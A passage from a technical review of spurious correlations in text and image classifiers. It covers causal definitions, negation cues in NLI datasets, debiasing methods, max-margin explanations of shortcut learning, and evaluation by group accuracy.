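- The text causes the label, the correlation comes from selection without confounding, and it is purely spurious.
- The text causes the label, the correlation comes from confounding without selection and is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to that of the text.

The last condition requires the confounder's effect on the label to be added to the text's effect, because if the confounder changed how the text affects the label, the relation between text and label would differ in each target distribution.

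The proof is short when the label causes the text. Write t for the part of the text that Z does not affect. An invariant predictor can do no better than p(y | t). Since t depends on the label but not on the confounder or the selection rule, p(t | y) is the same under P and Q. The label proportions p(y) are the same by assumption, so the joint distribution p(t, y) = p(t | y) p(y) is also the same. Therefore p(y | t) and the predictor's accuracy do not change either. In the worked example, g corresponds to t and has 75% accuracy under both distributions.

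The shifts in this theorem partly overlap with those of He and colleagues. He and colleagues hold p(b) fixed and let p(y | b) change, while Veitch and colleagues hold p(y) fixed and let the frequency of the cue within each label change. The worked example satisfies both conditions. Suppose instead that half of the negated pairs in the target are contradictions, as under Q, but 42.5% of the pairs without negation are contradictions, as under P. Contradictions then fall from 50% to 44% of the data, which He and colleagues allow but causal compatibility rules out. If negation doubled in frequency and the labels stayed balanced, the shift would be causally compatible but would violate p(b) = q(b). The difference matters little in practice. In the case with 44% contradictions, g's predictions are still correct 75% of the time, though its "contradiction" predictions are now correct 70% of the time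 instead of 75%.

More importantly, the causal account gives a reason to expect one relation to change and another to stay the same, whereas He et al. simply assume that g is stable. Correlations that come from who wrote the data or how someone selected it will change with the writers and the selection.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. A second theorem shows that the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor over all compatible targets, if the correlation is purely spurious and every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another. The experiment with label names at a cheating rate of 1 does not meet the second condition, because each name occurs with only one label.

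Without pure spuriousness, requiring invariance can discard useful evidence. In a case like one Veitch and colleagues describe, a phrase appears in a review exactly when the film is a comedy and the rating is high. The phrase depends on the genre, so an invariant predictor must ignore it. Yet every review that contains it is positive in every compatible target distribution, so a predictor that used it would always do better.

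### Predicting a label and affecting it

Eisenstein uses his toy grammar of food reviews to separate how well a word predicts the label from how it affects the label. In the full version, each sentence has a topic, a verb with or without a negation, and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza was not too greasy". The verb and the adjective phrase determine whether the sentence is positive, and the topic has no effect.

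Half of the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how the topic goes with the sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If the topic word always matches the topic, the share of positive sentences among those with "pizza" is

[ (1 + α)/4 ] / (1/2) = (1 + α)/2

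With α = 0.6, "pizza" indicates a positive sentence 80% of the time. But replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, so "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it.

Two more probabilities, β₊ and β₋, set how often sentences contain a negation. A positive sentence affirms a favourable adjective with probability β₊ and otherwise negates an unfavourable one. A negative sentence affirms an unfavourable adjective with probability β₋ and otherwise negates a favourable one. If β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.6, then 10% of positive sentences and 40% of negative ones contain a negation, so a negated sentence is negative 80% of the time. By the test for competency problems, negation and "pizza" are equally suspect, although removing the negation would reverse the sentiment of every sentence that has one.

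If β₊ and β₋ are both 0.5, the grammar is in the balanced state described earlier, in which neither the negation nor the adjective predicts anything alone. Removing a negation still reverses the sentiment, so a word can affect the label without predicting it. Eisenstein points out that this balance requires every number in the grammar to have exactly the right value, and that a larger grammar would have more of these numbers. Nearly every word in real text will therefore predict some label to some extent. He concludes that correlation is necessary for a cue to be spurious in the causal sense, but not sufficient.

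He also argues that correlations like that of "pizza" are the ones likely to fail, because it is easy to imagine diners who prefer sushi and hard to imagine a population for whom "delicious" is an insult. Word frequencies differ between sources of text more readily than word meanings do. This is plausible, but β₊ and β₋ are also frequencies. If their values were swapped, 40% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones would contain a negation, and 80% of negated sentences would be positive. A model that had learned to treat negation by itself as evidence of a negative label would then be wrong on four out of five negated sentences, even though negation would affect each sentence as it did before. A word's correlation with the label can therefore change even when the word has a causal effect.

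### Negation as the hard case

Negations in real datasets behave much like those in the grammar. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) checked by hand whether removing the negation would change the correct label in 100 SNLI pairs and 100 MNLI pairs containing one. The table gives the share of negations that could be removed without changing the label.

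| Correct label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38% | 78% |
| Neutral | 93% | 83% |
| Contradiction | 24% | 24% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

Removing the negation changes the label in about half of the pairs. In those pairs, a predictor that gives both versions the same answer must get one of them wrong. Among contradictions, where the cue is strongest, removing the negation changes the label about three times in four.

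The proportion varies widely between tasks. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, which applies the same test to other datasets, reports that 97.7% of negations in QNLI and 97.4% in QQP do not affect the label, compared with 45.1% in CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

Adding a negation to a hypothesis doesn't always change the label in the same way either. The premise "Two people are working on computers" entails that they are near the computers, and Hossain and colleagues turn the pair into a contradiction by adding "not" to the hypothesis. But the premise "Young man walking dog" contradicts "The man is walking his cat", and adding "not" to that hypothesis produces an entailment. So "not" occurs mostly in contradictions partly because of which sentences crowd workers chose to negate, and not only because of what the word means.

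Veitch and colleagues can treat negation as a variable that should not matter because they take Z to be the writer's intention to use a negation, and the presence of a negation word only as a sign of that intention. For example, a worker asked to contradict a premise about smiling men might write "The man is not smiling" if they want to use a negation, and "The man is frowning" if they don't. Both hypotheses are contradictions, so a good model should give them the same label. Invariance to the writer's intention requires this, but it does not constrain the model's output for "The man is smiling", which nobody would write for that label.

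Deleting the word is a different intervention because it treats the text as the cause of the label. The researcher changes the text and then considers how a reader would label it. Eisenstein regards the causal direction as debatable in many tasks, since a writer may have had the label in mind, while an annotator has to read the text to choose one. In NLI, each direction applies at a different stage of data collection. Much of the disagreement about whether negation is spurious arises because researchers have different interventions in mind.

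Joshi and colleagues take the reader's perspective and measure a feature's effect on the label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature in an example that has it would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. Both are low for a director's name, and Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. The word "not" has high necessity for contradiction but low sufficiency, because whether it produces a contradiction depends on the rest of the sentence pair.

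To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. With so few examples, the standard error on the negation estimate is about 0.09, but the estimate agrees well with the three in four that Hossain and colleagues found for contradictions.

Joshi and colleagues also object that Veitch and colleagues' approach mostly assumes purely spurious correlations, which are uncommon in language tasks. This is a fair objection to the worst-case theorem, but the theorem on invariant predictors does not require that assumption when the label causes the text, as Veitch and colleagues think it does in MNLI.

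A model that ignores "not" altogether also fails, and current models often do this. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on questions and then on negated versions of them. When the first answer was right, the models repeated it for the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, such as by answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. Few people would ask such questions, and a model may be treating some of them as typing mistakes, but the results are a reason not to train models to be invariant to the word itself.

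### Removing and balancing the two kinds of feature

If necessary features differ from irrelevant ones in this way, the same remedy should not work equally well on both. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI with RoBERTa. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them neutral. Their main necessary feature was word overlap, and they also ran some tests on negation.

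They first tried to remove the feature from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer predicts the label. The method trains a linear classifier to detect the feature in these numbers, deletes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. Removing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. Word overlap became hard to detect only after about 300 rounds, and at that point accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap fell sharply. The results for negation were less clear, since accuracy stayed much higher than for overlap before it suddenly dropped. The broad pattern supports He and colleagues' earlier warning against deleting features that carry meaning.

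Balancing keeps the feature and makes the labels equally common among examples with and without it. Joshi and colleagues balanced the data, trained RoBERTa on only one of the two groups and tested it on both. The choice of training group made little difference for "!!" but a large difference for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in their training data.

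They explain that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend on a synonym, such as "the whole week" for "the entire week", while a low-overlap one may require knowing that the northern part of Canada is cold. This is convincing, but the test is harsher than the balancing a developer would do, because the model never saw the other group. It shows that equal label proportions don't make performance equal. The researchers suggest that models also need more examples of the rare combinations, or need to be larger.

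The last experiment tested whether debiased models still represent the cue. It measured how much a model's representation shortens a description of which examples have the cue, so a higher value means the cue is easier to extract.

| Training | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
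| Product of models | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that a biased model gets right. None of the four debiasing methods made negation or overlap harder to extract, and most made them slightly easier to extract. Joshi and colleagues reason that a model that has learned to interpret "not good" must keep track of the "not". The two methods that use the groups directly made the irrelevant mark harder to extract, but the other two did so only slightly or not at all. So finding a cue inside a debiased model is poor evidence that the debiasing failed, at least for cues that carry meaning.

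### Working without a full causal model

This view requires some knowledge of what causes what, and the usual objection is that nobody has that knowledge for language. Training data contain what people happened to write, without any interventions, and Bell and Wang cite researchers who consider it hopeless to recover causes from such data. In a first sample of 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. Most authors used other standards, such as whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or caused social harm.

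Eisenstein accepts that a complete causal model of every possible sentence is out of reach, but replies that a particular test needs only a small piece of one. For example, anyone who knows films can say that the sentiment of a review should not change with the names of the actors, and this is enough to build a test by swapping names. He regards stress tests, added training examples, penalties and worst-group accuracy as ways of using such partial causal knowledge, and holds that without that knowledge no definition of spuriousness means much.

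The edits in *UNMASK* guard against other explanations for a high rate of "contradiction" answers on sentences with "not". To remove a negation, the editor has to rephrase the sentence instead of deleting a word. The only causal knowledge the editor needs is the judgement that the edit does not change the correct answer.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply the same idea to open-ended answers. They collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer requires, using a policy developed with domain experts. They then trained the model to respond equally well to both prompts only in pairs where the difference does not matter. They report that differences between groups shrank without a loss of overall quality, and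 that the model still adapted its answers where the information mattered.

Such knowledge can also be mistaken, and a penalty based on it then does harm. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts responses by length and penalises a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, for scoring different lengths differently. This makes sense if length is only padding. But Veitch and colleagues mention enthusiastic reviewers who write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful because of the detail. If longer answers are better for that reason, a reward model trained to score all lengths alike becomes worse at recognising good answers.

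## The view that the training method, not the shift, causes reliance on cues

In the negation example, the cue improves predictions on the training distribution P because the stable feature g is right only 75% of the time. But models also rely on cues in tasks where the stable feature is always right, which Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call perception tasks. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, they attribute this reliance to the standard training method. In one of their examples, a model predicts from a photo whether a celebrity is blond. Hair colour determines the answer, yet trained models also use the person's gender, which only partly predicts it.

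### A covariate shift that changes the cue

Suppose g is right 100% of the time in the negation example, while the four kinds of pair keep the shares they had under P and the shares they had under the target distribution Q. A pair is then a contradiction exactly when g indicates one, so p(y | x) is the same under both distributions. The best predictor under P follows g, ignores negation and scores 100% under both. When g was right only 75% of the time, p(y | x) differed between P and Q.

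The share of contradictions among negated pairs still falls from 80% to 50%. This share is an average over the values of g:

p(y | b) = Σ p(y | g, b) p(g | b)

The factor p(y | g, b) stays fixed, but p(g | b) changes, because the negated pairs conflict in meaning 80% of the time under P and 50% of the time under Q. The shift is therefore dataset bias under He and colleagues' definition, which is based on the cue, and covariate shift if we consider the whole input. HANS fits this reading fairly well, since its labels follow the same rule as MNLI's.

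A predictor that has learned p(y | x) is still correct under such a shift if the inputs in Q also occur in P, as they do in the negation example. But many HANS sentences have no close counterpart in MNLI, so a model could be right about every kind of sentence in MNLI and still have learned the wrong rule for HANS.

### Choosing a cue over a perfect feature

To show that ordinary training can go wrong even when a perfect feature is available, Puli and colleagues built a small artificial task. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The cue z equals y in 90% of the training examples and in 10% of the test examples. The model sees 300 numbers:

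x = (B × z, y, 298 random numbers)

The random numbers come from a standard normal distribution and do not depend on the label. The factor B is 10, which makes the cue ten times as large as the stable feature. Puli and colleagues chose a large value to match the common finding that networks learn cues first.

The model is linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. It could classify every example correctly by giving weight to y alone. After training on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on the test examples. Training for 50,000 epochs reduced the training loss to about 10⁻⁹, so the model was not stuck at a poor solution, but its test accuracy still did not rise above chance. A two-layer neural network trained on 3,000 examples of a similar task also scored below 40%.

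On new examples in which the cue matched the label, the linear model was right about 90% of the time, and on new exceptions, where the cue was wrong, it was right about 30% of the time. Since the noise is normally distributed, these figures imply that the cue contributed more than twice as much to the model's output as the stable feature did. The model had fitted the exceptions in the training data by memorising their random numbers, which doesn't help it classify new exceptions.

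### Why the largest margin favours the cue

The explanation starts from the loss. An example's margin m is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual loss for two labels is

log(1 + e^(−m))

which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps increasing the weights after every prediction is correct. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a linear model trained in this way approaches the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The model ends up with whichever features achieve these margins most cheaply.

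Using the stable feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The cue is B times as large, so a weight of 1/B gives the same margin and reduces the sum to 1/B², or 0.01 when B is 10. But this gives the exceptions a margin of −1, which the model has to correct with something other than the cue.

Noise can do this. Suppose there are k exceptions and each example has d random numbers. Let the weights on these numbers be a small multiple γ of the sum of the exceptions' random numbers, each multiplied by its exception's label. Each exception's own random numbers are then part of the weights. The sum of d squared standard normal numbers is about d, so the exception's margin rises by about γd. For any other example, the products are as often negative as positive, so their sum is only of order γ√(kd). With many random numbers, d is much larger than √(kd), and the weights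 can correct the exceptions while barely changing the margins of the other examples.

A simplified calculation shows how the model divides the work. Let s be the stable feature's contribution to the margin, u the cue's, and c the noise's contribution for each exception. Ignoring chance overlaps between the random numbers of different examples, the model has to minimise

s² + u²/B² + c²k/d

subject to s + u ≥ 1 for ordinary examples and s − u + c ≥ 1 for exceptions. If B is large enough for the middle term to be negligible, the solution is

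s = 4k / (d + 4k) and u = d / (d + 4k)

With 10 exceptions and 1,000 random numbers, the stable feature contributes 0.04 and the cue 0.96, and the sum of squared weights is about 4% of what it would be with the stable feature alone. In this approximation, the cue outweighs the stable feature whenever d is greater than 4k. The experiment, with about 100 exceptions and 298 random numbers, is slightly below that threshold, yet the model relied mainly on the cue. The overlaps are not small at that size, and the weights may still have been some way from their final direction.

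Puli and colleagues' theorem accounts for the overlaps. It applies when fewer than a tenth of the n training examples are exceptions, d is at least C₁ k log(3n), and B is greater than C₂ √(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The cue then contributes more than the stable feature with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), and accuracy on new exceptions is no better than chance.

The proof covers a much narrower range of cases than the experiment might suggest. Its value for C₁ is over five million, so with 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples it would require more than four billion features. A corollary extends the result to models with fewer weights than training examples, which matters because other researchers had attributed reliance on cues to models having too many weights. With the same constants, the corollary would require about a hundred million examples even if only one were an exception.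 Constants in such proofs are often very loose, and the experiment suggests that these are too, but only the experiment supports the claim for data of ordinary size.

Penalising large weights is a standard remedy for memorising noise, but here it helped only a little. In a version of the task with 800 features, a very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and larger penalties made it worse than with no penalty. This agrees with the explanation, since the penalty further favours a cue that needs only a small weight.

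### Training for equal margins

A model that relies on the cue gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions, so Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. They prove that if the linear model has fewer weights than training examples and all its margins are equal, it must use only the stable feature. Equal margins impose one equation per example, so there are more equations than weights. Because the noise is random, the weights can satisfy every equation only if the noise weights are zero, barring an improbable coincidence. Without noise, the cue raises the margin of an ordinary example and lowers that of an exception by the same amount, so its weight must also be zero for the margins to be equal.

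Puli and colleagues tested four loss functions that discourage margins from growing past a certain point. One, spectral decoupling, comes from earlier work and adds a multiple of the squared output to the usual loss. Another, σ-stitch, follows the usual loss up to a chosen margin and then rises. In the linear task, all four brought test accuracy to or near 100%.

They also tried the losses on three real tasks. The cue was gender when classifying hair colour, the background when classifying bird photos, and mentions of demographic groups when detecting toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy. They chose training settings using group labels in the validation set for the figure before each slash, and using only the ordinary labels for the figure after it. Like JTT, Correct-n-Contrast is a two-stage method that uses an ordinarily trained model to guess which examples are exceptions.

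| Training | Hair colour | Bird photos | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

The new losses have their clearest advantage when nobody has labelled the groups. With group labels, they are about level with the better two-stage method on two of the tasks. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on hair colour is 9.4 points. The two-stage methods may also have done unusually badly. JTT scored 71.7% on the bird photos here, while *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* reports 86.7% for it, which is higher than any of the new losses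 reached.

None of these tasks is NLI. The proof does not apply to them, because the networks have more weights than training examples. Many solutions then have equal margins, and some of them use the cue.

### Large learning rates

Ordinary training can give very different results on the same data. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy in classifying hair colour varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the strength of the penalty on weights. They suggest that when both are large, training becomes too unstable for the margins to grow, which has much the same effect as their loss functions.

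Barsbey and colleagues studied the learning rate more systematically, on image tasks in which the stable feature determines the label. In one task, the model has to recognise a handwritten digit, and the cue is its colour, which is the usual one for that digit in 97.5% of the training images. In another, the model has to recognise the left of two digits, and the cue is the brighter digit on the right. In the test images, the cue is unrelated to the label. They trained most networks to 100% training accuracy. The table gives test accuracy at the worst and best learning rates they used.

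| Network | Coloured digits | Paired digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% to 76.1% | 69.3% to 72.5% |
| ResNet18 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 85.4% to 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 55.7% to 86.4% | 42.0% to 95.7% |

Larger learning rates generally did better, up to the point where training broke down. For ResNet50 on paired digits, the learning rate made a difference of more than 50 points. The training and test data stayed the same, so the shift between them can't explain that difference. The effect was small for the fully connected network, however, and only 0.1 points on a harder task that paired objects with digits. On a hair-colour task, the best rate raised the worst-group accuracy of a pre-trained image model from 40.9% to 48.2%.

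Other training choices can have a similar effect to the learning rate. With ResNet18 on the coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues reached about 90% to 92% by tuning the batch size, the momentum of the training steps, or a loss that emphasises difficult examples. Tuning the learning rate gave 92.2%, and adding a penalty on large weights raised this to 94.3%, although such a penalty did little good in Puli and colleagues' linear task.

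Their explanation differs from Puli and colleagues'. Early in training, a network mostly follows the cue and misclassifies the exceptions. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about the exceptions. Suppose the output favours the cue's label by 2 on every example. The usual loss is then 0.13 for an ordinary example and 2.13 for an exception. If 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, they account for 30% of the total loss. If the output favours the cue's label by 6, they account for 98%. The exceptions then largely determine the next steps, which push the network away from the cue, just as giving the exceptions more weight would. With small steps, the network can memorise the exceptions while its outputs are still small.

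In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy was higher when the share of the loss that came from exceptions reached a higher peak during training. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that they don't have a complete account. They also checked whether large learning rates bring the losses of ordinary examples and exceptions closer together, as equal margins would. On both digit tasks, the two losses were closer with a small rate, which counts against Puli and colleagues' explanation, at least for these tasks. All these experiments used images or artificial data, so they don't show whether the learning rate has a similar effect on cues in text.

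### Generative classifiers

A more radical change is to train the model to predict the input from the label. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x) directly. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built such classifiers for text and images. For text, they trained a small language model on comments that each began with a special token for the label. To classify a new comment, they computed its probability after each label token and picked the label that made the comment more probable. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and picked the label with which the model removed the noise most accurately.

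They expected this to help because an ordinary classifier can stop learning too early. Once a cue lets it answer most examples confidently and correctly, those examples have almost no further effect on its weights. A generative model has to predict the whole input, so learning the cue isn't enough. Consistent with this, measurements on the comments showed that the average effect of an ordinary example on the weights soon vanished for the ordinary classifier but increased slightly for the generative one.

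The table compares the methods on five tasks. Shifted accuracy is measured on the worst group or on data from a new source, depending on the task. The best alternative is the highest score among three methods designed to counter reliance on cues. No method used group labels to train the models or choose their settings.

| Task | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: best alternative | Shifted: generative | Unshifted: ordinary | Unshifted: generative |
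|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photos | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| Hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Cell images, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| Comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The very large gain on the bird photos is partly due to a weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, and the ordinary one scored 32.2%, compared with 70.8% in Puli and colleagues' experiments. The generative classifier's 79.4% is about what the margin losses achieved. On the comments, its gain came with a loss of almost 11 points in average accuracy. Some of that gain may come from labeling more comments toxic, which would raise accuracy on toxic comments in small groups and lower it elsewhere.

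Li and colleagues also used the comments to compare three ways of training the same language model. When the label came at the end of the text, so that the model predicted the label from the comment, worst-group accuracy was 35.7%. When the model also had to predict the words of the comment, without knowing the label, it was 35.4%. When the label came at the start, so that the model predicted the words from the label, it was 61.4%. Learning to model text therefore reduced reliance on the cue only when the model learned how the text depends on the label.

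By Bayes' rule, a generative classifier that had learned P exactly would give the same p(y | x) as an exact ordinary classifier. In the original negation example, it would also call every negated pair a contradiction. Any advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from differences in what the two kinds of model learn from limited data.

In an artificial task, Li and colleagues found that the advantage of a generative method depended on how well the stable feature separated the labels. They compared a simple generative method with logistic regression, its ordinary counterpart, on data with a cue that was right 90% of the time. When the stable feature separated the labels almost perfectly, the generative method gave the cue almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the stable feature noisier, so that it alone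 would be right about 95% of the time, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, both with and without a shift. Generative classifiers also take a lot of computation to run. The image versions need at least 100 passes through the network for each possible label, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call impractically high at present.

### What the shift still explains

These results show that the training method can cause a model to rely on a cue, but the size of the error depends on the shift. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the model is about 90% accurate on ordinary examples and 30% accurate on exceptions, which works out to 84% on new data from P and 36% on the test data. The model and the cue are the same in both cases. The definition from He and colleagues accounts for the drop from 84% to 36%, and the maximum-margin argument explains why accuracy on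 P is 84% rather than the 100% that the stable feature would achieve.

This suggests a test of whether a cue is useful under P. If the cue adds nothing, a model that stops using it should do at least as well on ordinary held-out data. The generative classifier did better on unshifted bird photos, which is consistent with the cue adding nothing in a perception task. On MNLI, DRiFt and group DRO both slightly lowered BERT's accuracy, which looks more like the original negation example. This evidence is weak, since a debiasing method can lower accuracy for other reasons.

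### Whether the text determines the label in NLI

Puli and colleagues' argument applies to NLI only if the meaning of the two sentences determines the label, and annotators often disagree about the label. In SNLI, all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues had checked. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and some is about whether the two sentences describe the same event, as with the boats in different oceans. Disagreement was especially common among the MNLI pairs left after Phang and colleagues' filtering.

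The best predictor can ignore a cue even when readers disagree about the label. Puli and colleagues point out that their conclusion about the best predictor requires only that the rest of the input add no information about the label once the stable feature is known. If 60% of readers would call a pair a contradiction and 40% would call it neutral, whether or not it contains a negation, the best predictor still ignores the negation. They mention the toxic comments as a case where some labels are ambiguous and a perfect stable feature may not exist.

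SNLI probably violates even the weaker condition, because most of its labels record what a worker was asked to write. When the meaning of a pair fits two labels, the wording can reveal which one the worker had in mind. This may be one reason RoBERTa scored higher than people on SNLI in Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, although a trained model also learns a dataset's conventions better than a casual annotator does.

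Ambiguity of this kind would justify only limited reliance on the cue. Suppose that in the negation example g determines the label for 90% of pairs and gives no evidence about the other 10%, whether or not they contain a negation. The best predictor under P uses g for the clear pairs and negation for the rest. On the unclear pairs it is right 80% of the time when there is a negation and 57.5% when there isn't, so its accuracy over all pairs is 96.2%. Under Q, its accuracy is 95%, a fall of about one point. BERT's accuracy falls far more on the non-entailed pairs in HANS.

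The HANS pairs aren't ambiguous either, since linguists made few mistakes on them, so annotator disagreement can't explain failures of this kind. A preference for large margins could explain them, but a simpler possible explanation is that MNLI contains few pairs that would train a model not to rely on full word overlap. Even if the text determines the label, the model may not have learned to extract the part of the meaning that does so. For such a model, g is still an imperfect feature, and word overlap still improves its predictions under P.

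## What different test sets reveal about generalisation

A single accuracy figure can hide a model's reliance on a cue, but separate figures for each group of examples that share a cue value and a label often reveal it. These group figures also determine the model's accuracy under any target distribution that fits He and colleagues' definition of dataset bias.

### Why a same-source test hides the cue

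In the worked example with negation, where g is right 75% of the time, the predictor that follows the cue scores 76% under the training distribution P. A second predictor could also score 76% without using negation as a cue, if it was right on 76% of the pairs in every group. Under the target Q, the first would score 70% and the second 76%. A test set from P can't distinguish the two predictors because it estimates only the score under P.

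The loss under Q can be much larger. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the predictor with the lowest expected loss under P can be nearly perfect there and still fail under another distribution. For instance, suppose every pair contained a cue that was right 99% of the time under P, while g was right 75% of the time. The best predictor under P would follow the cue and score 99%. If the cue were wrong 99% of the time in the target distribution, the same predictor would score 1% there.

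The test set contains evidence of the cue, but averaging hides it. Under P, 4% of the pairs are negated entailments, so a test set of 10,000 pairs has about 400 of them, and the cue-following predictor gets every one wrong. To notice this, someone has to suspect negation and sort the test pairs by whether they contain it.

A test set also needs enough exceptions to the cue. In He and colleagues' experiment with label names, a test set built like the training data would have had none at a cheating rate of 1. The smallest of Sagawa and colleagues' six MNLI groups makes up 0.7% of their training data. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would contain about 74 pairs from that group, and an accuracy of 66% on them would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

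### Accuracy as a weighted average over groups

For a trained model f, let A(b, y) be its accuracy on the group with cue value b and label y. Its accuracy under Q is the average of these group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is:

accuracy under Q = Σ q(b, y) A(b, y)

An evaluator can split up any accuracy in this way, but in general has to measure A again for each new Q. Under He and colleagues' definition, measuring it once is enough. Within a group, b and y don't vary, so only g can change the model's answer. Because the definition assumes conditional independence and a fixed p(g | y), g has the same distribution within the group under P and Q, so A(b, y) stays the same. A(b, y) also stays the same under the weaker assumption that p(g | y, b) is fixed.

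This argument doesn't require p(b) = q(b), so the formula still applies if negation becomes more common. It also covers Barsbey and colleagues' version of the shift, which changes the distribution of the spurious features given the label, as long as those features are independent of the core features given the label.

In the worked example, the cue-following predictor is right on 100% of negated contradictions, 0% of negated entailments and 75% of the remaining pairs. Weighting these accuracies by each group's share under P gives 0.16 × 100% + 0.04 × 0% + 0.80 × 75% = 76%, and using the shares under Q gives 70%. The table adds three other tests.

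| Test | Negated contradictions | Negated entailments | Other pairs | Follows the cue | Follows g alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16% | 4% | 80% | 76% | 75% |
| Q | 10% | 10% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Cue reversed | 4% | 16% | 80% | 64% | 75% |
| Negated pairs only, balanced | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Negated entailments only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

The cue-following predictor would score 100% on a test containing only negated contradictions, so its score can range from 0% to 100% depending on which examples the test includes. Compared with g alone, it gains 25 points of accuracy on negated contradictions and loses 75 points on negated entailments. Following the cue therefore improves overall accuracy only if negated contradictions outnumber negated entailments by more than three to one.

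*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes a test set by the share of its examples that come from the minority group. When that share is 0, the test measures error on the majority group. When it is 1, the test measures error on the minority group, and when it is one half, the average of the two. Among the negated pairs here, entailments are the minority under P, and the cue-following predictor's accuracy falls linearly from 100% to 0% as the share of entailments rises from 0 to 1.

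### Accuracy on a mixture, reliance on a cue, and the worst case

The scores under P and Q are accuracies on particular mixtures of groups. Such a score is useful to someone whose data have about the same mixture, but it doesn't measure reliance on the cue. A predictor that ignored negation and was right on 70% of pairs in every group would also score 70% under Q.

Measuring reliance on a cue requires comparing examples that have the same label but differ in whether they contain the cue. The cue-following predictor is right on 75% of the entailments without a negation and on none of those with one. The 0% alone wouldn't show this reliance, because a model that always answered "contradiction" would also score 0%. Similarly, BERT's scores of 4% to 16% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS are informative because the same model scored 84% on MNLI, which it could not have done by always answering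 "entailment". Its average over the six parts of HANS is about 55%, which could easily be mistaken for guessing.

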